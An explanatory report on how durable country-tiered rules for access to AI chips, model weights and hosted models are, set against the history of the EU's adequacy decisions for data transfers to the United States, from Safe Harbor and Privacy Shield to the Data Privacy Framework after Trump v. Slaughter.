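# How durable are country-tiered regimes for access to frontier models and compute?

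## What is a country-tiered regime, and what would it mean for one to last?

A country-tiered regime is a set of rules that grants, limits or refuses access to a technology according to the group in which a government or company has placed each country. Such regimes help decide who may buy the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), who may hold a copy of a strong AI model, and who may use one over the internet. Malaysia's position under the American regime changed on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator in Johor, the southern state that has become the country's main data-centre hub, could order an advanced chip from Nvidia, the American chip designer, and its location in Malaysia did not trigger a licence requirement. From that day, the supplier needed a licence from the US government before it could ship.

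The change came with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. The Bureau's November 2026 chip rule added Malaysia and four other countries to the destinations that need a licence, because BIS saw a higher risk there of chips being diverted to buyers whom US law bars.

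For eighteen months, the Malaysian operator's earlier freedom depended on BIS's statement that it would not enforce its own regulation. Since January 2025, US rules had included a worldwide licence requirement for such chips as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into three tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but formally removed it only in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

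On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the new rule and that he would ask Washington to clarify its licensing terms (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). Any of the other 62 without an American parent would need licences for advanced chips.

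### Chips, weights and services

Chips, model weights and hosted services differ in how easily a government can take access back.

Customs officers can inspect chips and their paperwork at the border, but what happens after delivery is harder to see. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and he wanted names and shipping manifests before accusing anyone. A chip can also serve a user in another country without moving. Chinese companies, which could not import advanced chips directly after 2022, reportedly leased computing power from data centres in South-east Asia instead (Mustaffa, 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*). The November 2026 chip rule therefore also covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply large volumes of computing to Chinese companies.

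Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. They are files, so a copy works as well as the original and can leave a country without going through customs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first export controls on them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The November 2026 chip rule deleted the export classification that BIS had created to control weights.

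A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls. Users send prompts over the internet and never hold the weights, so the provider can end access at any moment. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals wherever they were. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes. Lawyers still dispute whether using a hosted model is an export.

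A country moved to a lower tier therefore keeps the chips already in its data centres, though it may face new conditions on using them, and has trouble buying more. In practice it also keeps any weights it has copied, but it can lose a hosted service the same day. The government that sets the tiers can tighten access to a hosted service after a year of generous terms, but it cannot recall weights that went abroad during that year.

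### Who draws the list, and what a place on it permits

A tier is a group of countries that receive the same treatment for a given technology. In the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, tiers mostly take the form of lettered country groups, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A mainly records membership of international export-control arrangements, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries in Group B get favourable treatment for certain exports. Group D contains countries of concern, with separate columns for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile risks. Its fifth column, D:5, lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group E contains countries that the US designates as supporters of terrorism or embargoes unilaterally.

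The groups overlap, so Taiwan appears in A, B and D. More than one agency determines their membership. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its list prevails where it disagrees with the BIS table.

Whether a particular sale may go ahead depends on more than the country's letter. The seller first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled items, and checks whether it needs a licence for that destination. If it does, the seller looks for a licence exception, a standing permission that makes an application unnecessary. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that country groups matter chiefly at this second step. Where no exception applies, the seller must apply for a licence, which is official permission for a specific transaction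 with a specific buyer. The outcome then depends heavily on review policy. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while officials weigh each application on its facts under case-by-case review.

For advanced chips, BIS writes the destinations into the licence requirement itself, so Malaysia's access could narrow while it stayed in Group B. BIS kept a downgrade in status as one possible penalty for countries that tolerate evasion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

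The AI Diffusion Rule sorted destinations into three tiers by the risk of diversion and misuse. By Steptoe's count, it put 19 in a low-risk tier, where chip exports were generally unrestricted, and 25 in an embargoed tier, where they were effectively forbidden. Every other country could receive chips up to a limit.

### Territory, nationality and headquarters

Regulators also need a way to decide which country a transaction belongs to, and the place of delivery is only one answer.

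Nationality is another. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent US residents, or protected persons such as refugees, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

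The headquarters test depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based, not on the buyer's own address. BIS introduced it for advanced chips in November 2023 and restated it in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Suppliers to three operators on the same road in Johor can therefore face different rules. They have needed a licence since 2023 if the operator's parent is Chinese, and since November 2026 if its owners are Malaysian. If the parent is American, they still need no licence, provided that they report the shipments.

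BIS can also restrict individual firms. In late November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over chip diversion, and six related firms to its Entity List of parties subject to special licensing. Malaysia then advised its data centres not to host or serve them, Tan reported. A country's tier is therefore a rough guide to what any one firm there can buy, and the list of countries may look stable while firms' access changes considerably.

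### The European list for personal data

The longest record of a comparable list comes from privacy law. The European Union forbids firms to send personal data abroad unless a legal ground allows it. The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission judges whether the country's laws and institutions provide protection that matches the EU's in substance ("essential equivalence"), a standard that the EU's courts have made stricter over time. Countries with adequacy decisions form a top tier, and all others fall below it. Courts have struck down two of the three decisions for the United States, so the European list is useful for studying how tiers fail.

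The EU's adequacy list differs from the American lists in its default. EU law bans data transfers to other countries unless a listing or another legal ground permits them, while US export law mostly allows trade unless a listing restricts it. When a European adequacy decision falls, the ban returns and firms have to find another ground, usually standard contractual clauses, the model contract terms that let a firm send data to a country without an adequacy decision. Ending an American restriction often increases access instead, so a count of failed listings means little unless it separates the two kinds. The AI Diffusion Rule would have moved US chip law towards the European pattern, since it required licences for the whole world and then exempted favoured countries.

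### Four measures of durability

A regime can last in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to measure four things separately.

Legal survival is the simplest sense in which a regime can last. It means that no court has annulled the rule or finding and its maker has not withdrawn it. The date when legal survival ends is easy to establish but can be misleading. The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in place for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

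Stability of membership means that countries stay in the same tiers. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela out of Group B and into four of the columns of Group D. In 2020 it moved Russia and Yemen to less favourable groups and noted that exporters to both would lose certain licence exceptions. The system of groups survived these changes, but that was little help to exporters with customers in Venezuela.

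A tier's terms can also change while its members stay the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. China remained in the same country groups, so the country table did not show the change.

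The measure that matters most to a firm with a half-finished building is how much notice it gets before the rules change. The AI Diffusion Rule gave exporters about four months before most of its requirements applied, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reported at the time. BIS released the text of the November 2026 chip rule three days before it took effect, though data centres already serving Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. The Venezuelan change applied on the day of publication, and Anthropic's June 2026 letter came without warning. Long notice also has a drawback for the rule-maker, because the AI Diffusion Rule's four months gave a new administration time to take office and abandon the rule two days before compliance was due.

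Only legal survival and, with some care, membership can be summarized by a single number, the annual failure rate. This is the chance that a listing still in force will end within a year because a court strikes it down or its maker withdraws it. Suppose an authority lists nine countries. Over the next five years, seven keep their places throughout, one loses its place after two years and another after three. That makes 35 + 2 + 3 = 40 years of listing and two failures, a rate of 2 ÷ 40, or 5% a year. If that rate held, a new listing would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95¹⁰).

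The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is a strong assumption because one judgment or one election can end many listings together. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, ended all three of its tiers at once. Most country lists have also had few failures, so one more or one fewer would change the rate considerably. The rate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

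### What unsettles a list

The three sources of instability are litigation, political revision and commercial uncertainty. Courts ended the two adequacy findings for the United States, and they may also affect AI access rules. A company sued over the June 2026 directive eleven days after the Commerce Department sent it.

Political revision can happen without a lawsuit or a change of government. In January 2026 the US administration eased the terms for China's chip purchases, and in November it tightened controls on China's rented computing. The tightening came as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and while the Commerce Secretary was under pressure over reports that his department had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

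Commercial uncertainty results from the other two and can begin before either has produced a rule. Banking executives estimated that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres by 13 November, three days before BIS released its text (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Some of those deals may since have resumed.

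Uncertainty also creates pressure for the next change. Industry and allied governments protested before the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, and Malaysia began bargaining within days of the new rule. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he had raised the matter with Trump in Manila. He said Malaysia would accept conditions on American firms but no similar limits on Chinese or other investors. The condition he described, that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, is separate from the licence needed to import Nvidia's chips. BIS is taking public comments on the licence requirement until 19 January 2027.

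## Why did European courts strike down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield?

Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield were the first two EU decisions that let personal data flow freely to companies in the United States. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, after about 15 years, and Privacy Shield in July 2020, after about four. Under both arrangements, American companies promised to protect Europeans' data, but American law let intelligence agencies obtain that data from them and gave the Europeans concerned no effective remedy in court. The European Commission had judged the protection adequate but had no power to change American law.

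### How the Commission lists a country

According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission lists a country by proposing a decision, getting an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators), getting approval from representatives of the member states, and adopting the decision. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can later ask the Commission to amend or withdraw a decision if they think it exceeds the Commission's powers.

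Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, the Commission must examine a country's privacy statutes, its respect for the rule of law, its national security legislation, its public authorities' access to data, and whether people whose data arrives from the EU can enforce their rights there. An adequacy decision is therefore a finding about how a foreign state works, even when it comes out of a trade negotiation. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years.

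A listing also binds national regulators while it is in force, so they cannot block transfers on the ground that the Commission misjudged the country's law.

### Two ways to attack a listing

An opponent can ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the decision, but must sue within two months and show that the decision concerns it directly. Fortune (2016) explained these requirements when Digital Rights Ireland, a civil-liberties group, brought such an action against Privacy Shield. In *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v European Commission*, the court dismissed the action as inadmissible without considering American surveillance, because the group had no legal interest of its own in the outcome, as *Complaint against the EU US Privacy Shield failed* (2017) reported.

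The route that worked starts with a complaint to a national privacy regulator, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015). Anyone whose data has been or could be sent abroad can complain. The regulator must examine the complaint even if the Commission has listed the country as adequate, but it cannot overrule the Commission. If it rejects the complaint, the person can challenge the rejection in a national court. If it finds the complaint convincing, it must be able to go to that court itself. If the national court also doubts that the adequacy decision is valid, it must refer the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can declare the decision invalid.

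This second route is slow, but anyone with an account at a company that transfers data under the framework can use it, and the two-month limit does not apply. Safe Harbor could still be challenged 13 years after the Commission adopted it.

### Safe Harbor and its exception

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2000) created Safe Harbor under the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR. The decision covered American companies that chose to join, not the United States as a whole. To join, a company had to send the US Commerce Department a letter, signed by one of its officers, describing its use of European data and its privacy policy. The letter also had to name a government body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, with power to act against the company for unfair or deceptive practices. The Commerce Department kept the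 list of members, which by September 2013 contained 3,246 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

Safe Harbor members promised to follow a set of privacy principles, but the requirements of national security, public interest and law enforcement took precedence over those principles. An annex stated that where US law imposed a conflicting obligation, a company had to obey the law whether or not it belonged to Safe Harbor. A member that received a valid surveillance demand could therefore hand over European data without breaking its promises.

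This exception drew wide attention in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the scale of American surveillance. One programme, PRISM, collected communications from large internet companies. In November 2013 the Commission reported that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be a member of Safe Harbor, and it called the scheme one of the conduits through which US agencies reached European data. It also found that many members were not fully following the scheme's principles.

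The Commission could have withdrawn the listing at that point, but it concluded that doing so would harm the companies that relied on Safe Harbor. It also concluded that the scheme could not continue in its existing form, so it made 13 recommendations for repairing it and opened talks with Washington in 2014. Those talks were still going on when the Court ruled.

### The 2015 judgment

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. He complained in Ireland because Facebook's European users had to sign up with its Irish subsidiary, which sent some or all of their data to servers in the United States. Citing Snowden's disclosures, he asked the Commissioner to stop those transfers.

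The Commissioner refused to investigate. He saw no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's own data, and he thought the European Commission's decision had settled whether the United States protected personal data adequately. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which in July 2014 asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's finding bound a national regulator.

On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's Safe Harbor decision did not prevent a regulator from examining a complaint. The judges also considered whether the decision was valid, which the High Court had not asked, because Schrems's complaint was in substance an attack on Safe Harbor and the High Court seemed to share his doubts.

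The directive did not define "adequate" protection. The Court held that a foreign country's protection need not be identical to the EU's, but its law or international commitments must provide protection "essentially equivalent" to what the EU guarantees under the directive and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a company could escape EU law by moving the data abroad and processing it there. The country may use different means from the EU's, provided that they work in practice.

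Three further rulings made listings more fragile. The Commission must check whether a finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt. A court examining a listing must take account of events since its adoption, so a listing can become unlawful even if its text hasn't changed. And because a bad finding would affect so many people's fundamental rights, the Commission has little discretion and judges must review its work strictly.

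Safe Harbor failed the test because its principles bound the companies that joined but not American public authorities, whose security requirements took priority over the principles without limit. The European Commission's 2000 decision contained no finding that US law restricted the authorities' access to the data or gave Europeans any legal protection against it. The Federal Trade Commission could hear commercial disputes but not complaints about government surveillance.

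The Court of Justice took much of its evidence from the Commission, whose 2013 reports it cited. The Commission had found that American authorities could use European data beyond what was strictly necessary for national security, and that Europeans had no way to see, correct or erase the data collected on them. The judges added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

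The court's formal reason for striking down Safe Harbor in 2015 was narrower. The Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its law or commitments, and the judges said they did not need to examine the privacy principles. They also struck down a clause that limited regulators' power to suspend transfers, because the Commission had no authority to restrict regulators in that way. Strictly, the judgment rejected a badly supported finding and left open the possibility that a better-reasoned one would survive.

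### What Privacy Shield added

The European Commission tried to supply the missing reasons in *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.7.2016 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2016), which created Privacy Shield nine months after Safe Harbor fell. Companies still certified themselves, since the Court had not objected to self-certification as long as someone detected and punished violations. The Commission obtained stricter privacy principles and closer supervision by the Commerce Department. It also announced an arbitration procedure for unresolved complaints and a joint annual review (European Commission, 2016).

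The larger change concerned surveillance. The Commission now described American intelligence law at length and concluded that any interference with Europeans' rights would be limited to what was strictly necessary. It relied on letters from senior US officials and on a 2014 directive by President Obama that restricted signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The letters also established an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The post went to a senior State Department official who was independent of the intelligence agencies and reported to the Secretary of State.

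The EU's privacy regulators had doubts from the start about whether US surveillance was proportionate, as the National Law Review reported when Digital Rights Ireland filed its action. More than 5,000 businesses nevertheless relied on Privacy Shield by the time the court struck it down, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU Court Issues Landmark Ruling on Transfer of Personal Data* (2020).

### The 2020 judgment

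The case that ended Privacy Shield began before Privacy Shield existed, as a challenge to standard contractual clauses. After the 2015 ruling, Ireland's Commissioner reopened Schrems's complaint, and Facebook said it sent much of its data to the United States under these clauses. Schrems rewrote his complaint to address them. The Commissioner provisionally agreed with him because a contract between two companies does not bind the NSA. On 31 May 2016 she took the matter to the High Court, a step the 2015 judgment said regulators must be able to take.

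Six weeks later the Commission adopted Privacy Shield. Facebook brought it into the case by arguing that the new finding bound the Commissioner. The High Court found that the United States processed Europeans' data on a mass scale without equivalent protection, and in May 2018 it sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice. Litigation that could reach Privacy Shield was therefore under way for the whole of its life, so its four-year duration reflects how long the courts took more than any decline in the arrangement.

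On 16 July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the essential equivalence test directly to American surveillance law and found two defects.

One was proportionality. Under the Charter, a government may limit privacy for national security, but the law that authorises the intrusion must itself define its limits in clear and precise rules, and it may allow only what is strictly necessary. The judges compared two American legal bases with that standard:

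- Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permits surveillance of non-Americans outside the United States. A special court approves whole programmes each year but does not check whether the agencies have chosen individual targets properly. The judges found no limits on the power in the statute, and no guarantees for the non-Americans it might affect.
- Executive Order 12333 lets the NSA collect data on its way to the United States, for example from cables on the Atlantic seabed. No court reviews this collection. President Obama's directive allowed agencies to collect in bulk when they had no specific target to search for, and the judges considered the limits on such collection too vague.

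The other defect was the lack of a remedy. The Charter entitles everyone whose rights are violated to a hearing before an independent tribunal. The US government conceded, in reply to a question from the Court, that President Obama's directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. The executive order gave them none either. The Commission had acknowledged in the Privacy Shield decision that some surveillance was not covered by any existing remedy, and it had relied on the ombudsperson to fill the gap.

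The judges found that the ombudsperson could not do so. The Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson, and nothing in the Privacy Shield decision protected the ombudsperson from dismissal. Nothing indicated that the ombudsperson could issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies either. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct violations, but individuals could not enforce that promise in court.

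The Court of Justice declared Privacy Shield invalid with immediate effect, so companies that relied on it alone had no grace period. The Court considered keeping it in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but decided there would be no vacuum because the GDPR contains fallback grounds for transfers, such as a person's explicit consent or the need to perform a contract with that person. Those grounds suit a hotel booking better than the continuous flow of a social network's data.

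### Why the contract clauses survived

Companies that sign standard contractual clauses promise to respect EU data protection law and give the people whose data they transfer the right to enforce many of the terms. Governments do not sign the clauses, so the clauses do not bind foreign intelligence agencies.

The High Court had asked whether that gap made the clauses invalid. The Court of Justice held that it did not, because the Commission makes no claim about any country's law when it approves contract terms for use anywhere in the world. In an adequacy decision, by contrast, the Commission declares that a particular country's law is good enough, and a court can find that declaration wrong.

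The court upheld the clauses on the condition that companies assess foreign law themselves. Before sending data, the exporter must check, with the recipient's help where appropriate, whether the law of the destination lets the recipient comply with the clauses. The data must still receive protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. If the clauses are not enough, the exporter must add safeguards, and if no safeguard would work, it must stop the transfers. A recipient that can no longer comply must tell the exporter and return or destroy the data it already holds. If a company fails to act, the national regulator must suspend or ban the transfers.

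A company that switched from Privacy Shield to standard contractual clauses therefore still had a legal basis for transferring data, but without the certainty of a Privacy Shield listing. American surveillance law was the same under either, but regulators could not act on their doubts about it while Privacy Shield was in force. After the Court struck it down, they had to consider those doubts company by company. The Court acknowledged that regulators in different member states might reach different conclusions, and noted that the European Data Protection Board can issue binding decisions to settle such differences.

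### The common cause

Both rulings rest on the same reasoning. The Commission may list a country only if that country's law in fact protects personal data about as well as EU law does. The protection has to work against the country's security agencies as well as its companies, since the Charter restricts public authorities too. In the United States, the agencies' powers came from statutes and presidential orders that overrode companies' promises. The Commission could not amend these, so it could only describe them and collect assurances from the US executive, which give nobody a right to sue. A listing on those terms would fail once someone challenged it before the Court of Justice.

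The 2015 judgment supports only part of this chain, because the Court formally faulted the Commission's missing findings, not American law. Privacy Shield's fate makes it hard to blame Safe Harbor's fall on careless drafting. The Commission knew the new test for four months before it published a draft of Privacy Shield, wrote a far longer analysis, and obtained new commitments from Washington, but it still lost on the substance.

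The political value of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield did not stop the Court of Justice from striking them down. In 2013 the Commission had cited the harm to member companies as a reason not to revoke Safe Harbor, but the Court gave that harm no weight when it decided whether Safe Harbor was lawful. The US government and two technology industry associations took part in the Privacy Shield case, but the judges focused on what American law permitted and what remedies it offered. The only practical consequence they considered was whether striking down the deal would create a legal vacuum, and they dismissed that concern in one paragraph.

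The United States, unlike the EU, could have fixed both defects by writing limits into its surveillance law and creating a body whose orders bound its intelligence agencies. The validity of the Commission's next adequacy decision for the United States, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, depends on whether later US changes went far enough.

### Would European intelligence services pass the same test?

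The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state alone, and the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law. A European intelligence service that taps a cable itself may therefore never face the test that the NSA failed. On this view, the Court compared American practice with an ideal rather than with what European governments do, and penalised American companies for the difference.

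The Irish High Court raised a version of this point when it asked the Court of Justice whether the standard should be EU law or the national laws of the member states and, if national law, whether the practice of their security services should count. The Court of Justice chose EU law, read in the light of the Charter. It relied on the principle, dating from 1970, that national law cannot determine the meaning or validity of EU law, and on the GDPR's aim of giving people the same protection throughout the Union. It also held that the treaty rule on national security did not help the United States, because that rule concerns only member states.

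This reply concerns jurisdiction and does not show that European services behave better. A more substantial reply is that the Court had already applied the same test to the EU itself. The requirements of clear rules and strict necessity come from a 2014 case brought by Digital Rights Ireland, in which the Court struck down an EU directive obliging telecoms companies to store data on everyone's communications. In October 2020, less than three months after striking down Privacy Shield, the Court ruled on a British rule that made telecoms companies pass data in bulk to the intelligence agencies, and held that EU law prohibits such a rule.

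Those cases cover surveillance that works through private companies, as PRISM does. They do not cover interception that a state carries out without ordering any company to help, so the objection still holds there, most clearly against the Court's criticism of the NSA's cable-tapping. But the Court also found that Section 702, which works through companies, failed the test.

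## Are today's data-transfer findings any safer?

The Data Privacy Framework of July 2023 is better designed than the two earlier EU–US arrangements that the Court of Justice struck down, and it has survived one lawsuit. It gives Europeans a stronger remedy against American surveillance than Privacy Shield did. In June 2026, however, the US Supreme Court removed a protection that the European Commission had relied on when it approved the framework, and no European court has yet considered that change. No other country on the Commission's list has ever lost its place, but the Court of Justice has never examined those listings.

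### What the Data Privacy Framework rests on

American companies still certify themselves, as they did under Privacy Shield, and the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) police their promises. The main changes concern the government's own conduct (Nash 2025, *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*). In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate. The Attorney General then set up the Data Protection Review Court by regulation, within the Justice Department, to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance.

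A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a national privacy regulator, which passes the complaint to Washington. A civil liberties officer in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies investigates and can order a remedy. The complainant can then appeal to the Review Court, where a special advocate represents the complainant's interests before three judges, who examine the classified file and whose decisions bind the agencies. Complainants do not have to prove that anyone collected their data, but they never find out whether anyone did. They are told only that either the review found no violation or the judges ordered a remedy.

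The Review Court is unusual because Congress did not create it. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain why in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which many targets of secret surveillance cannot do. A statute creating a special court would almost certainly have led to litigation over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal. The executive branch therefore restricted itself by regulation. The judges come from outside the government and serve fixed, renewable terms, and the Attorney General can remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity.

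American courts enforce such self-imposed rules while they remain in force. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive until someone repealed it. The weakness is that a president can revoke an executive order at any time. President Trump revoked more than 80 on the first day of his second term, as Nash points out, though he left this one in place. Christakis and his colleagues argue that the current Justice Department regulation is harder to remove, since the department would have to repeal it through a public, reasoned procedure.

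### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator, asked the General Court to annul the framework. He sued directly, as a private user of online services. An earlier direct action by Digital Rights Ireland had failed because the group lacked a legal interest. The General Court considered Latombe's arguments without deciding whether he had such an interest, and dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

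Latombe argued that the Review Court was not a real tribunal because it depended on the executive. The Attorney General must consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog for intelligence agencies, before appointing judges, and Latombe considered the Board part of the executive. The General Court answered that the Board must be bipartisan and its members cannot hold another government post. It also looked at the judges' qualifications, the limits on executive supervision and the effect of the judges' decisions on the agencies, and found the Review Court independent enough.

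He also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court replied that the 2020 Privacy Shield judgment did not require prior approval, so later review by the Data Protection Review Court was sufficient.

His remaining argument concerned companies that let software alone make important decisions about people, which the GDPR restricts but no general American law prohibits. The judges noted that the GDPR often still applies to the company, and that American laws cover the areas where such decisions matter most, such as credit, housing and employment. They thought the gap was too small to affect the finding.

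Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, makes a persuasive case that the General Court was more lenient than the Court of Justice would have been. The General Court drew on a European Court of Human Rights judgment about British surveillance, which leaves governments some discretion on national security, and set aside stricter Court of Justice rulings on data retention. Allioui also suggests that the General Court diluted the test by requiring "substantial" equivalence where the Court of Justice had required "essential" equivalence, but a reader of her analysis pointed out that the French text of the 2015 Safe Harbor judgment had already used "substantial".

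The ruling protects the framework less than its result suggests, because the General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in July 2023. Allioui sees this as a departure from the Court of Justice's rule that judges must take later events into account. Nash sees it as a normal limit on actions for annulment, in which a court reviews whether the Commission acted lawfully at the time. The Court of Justice laid down its rule in a case that a national court had referred to it, so the two rulings can be reconciled. On either reading, the General Court did not decide whether American protection is adequate now.

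Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that the General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges, and that a body based on an executive order is not a tribunal "established by law", as the Charter requires. He also disputes the General Court's rulings on prior approval for bulk collection and on the president's power to secretly update the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. It could avoid ruling on these arguments by deciding that Latombe had no right to sue.

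The argument about "established by law" would do the most lasting damage if it succeeded. The US government could fix a defect in the dismissal rules by rewriting a regulation. But if the Court of Justice required a statute, Congress would have to pass one, and the Supreme Court has since narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from the president.

### The oversight board loses its quorum

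Early in 2025 the Trump administration told the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign, and the president then dismissed all three. That left the Board without the quorum it needs to open new investigations, according to Nash. The framework relies on the Board to check whether the agencies follow the executive order and to review how the complaints system works.

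The Commission did not act in response to the removals. The Record's *European lawmaker says EU is committed to continuing data transfers to US* (2025) reported in March that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, had promised to uphold the framework and cited support from the FTC's chairman. In April the Commission told the European Parliament that it did not intend to repeal or suspend its decision for now and pointed to the executive order, which remained in force. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called the answer evasive.

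The dismissed members sued, arguing that the president broke the executive order meant to bind him, according to Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026). An appeals court paused their case until the Supreme Court decided the FTC case. Their dismissal also weakens one of the General Court's reasons. The court had accepted the Board's role in choosing judges because the Board was bipartisan, but the president had removed every Democrat by the time it ruled. The court could not take the removals into account because the case was about July 2023.

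### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump also dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without giving a cause. A 1914 statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, so Congress cannot stop the president from removing its commissioners at will.

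The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, made its case against the framework the same day in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The EU's treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection. A listed country must offer essentially equivalent protection, and the Commission had named the FTC as the American supervisor. By noyb's count, the Commission relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the listing in an orderly way, since only a unanimous change to the treaties could remove the independence requirement.

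The widely cited figure of 259 counts the Commission's mentions of the FTC, but a few paragraphs matter more because they show how far its reasoning depends on the commissioners' job security. *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), a letter of 31 July from the chair of the European Data Protection Board, pointed out that the Commission had expressly relied on the rule that a president could dismiss commissioners only for cause. That rule no longer holds. The Board asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework, but did not call for its suspension. *When the facts change, adequacy must be reviewed*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, called for a public reassessment with the support of 36 other organisations and academics.

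The framework's survival without that rule depends on how strictly European judges read "independent". In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany, holding that privacy regulators must be free from government influence even when they supervise only private firms. Verfassungsblog's analysis concludes that any adequacy decision therefore requires such independence. The Privacy Shield judgment supports that reading, since the court counted the ombudsperson's lack of protection from dismissal against the arrangement.

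On the other hand, an independent supervisor is one of several factors the GDPR requires the Commission to consider, and the Court of Justice has accepted that a foreign country may protect data by different means. No court has yet decided whether a foreign regulator whose members a president can remove at will could be good enough.

### The governments' reply

In early August, the Commission said it was still analysing the ruling (Newman, 2026, *EU Commission to study US court's Slaughter ruling*). EU and US officials said more at a privacy conference in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

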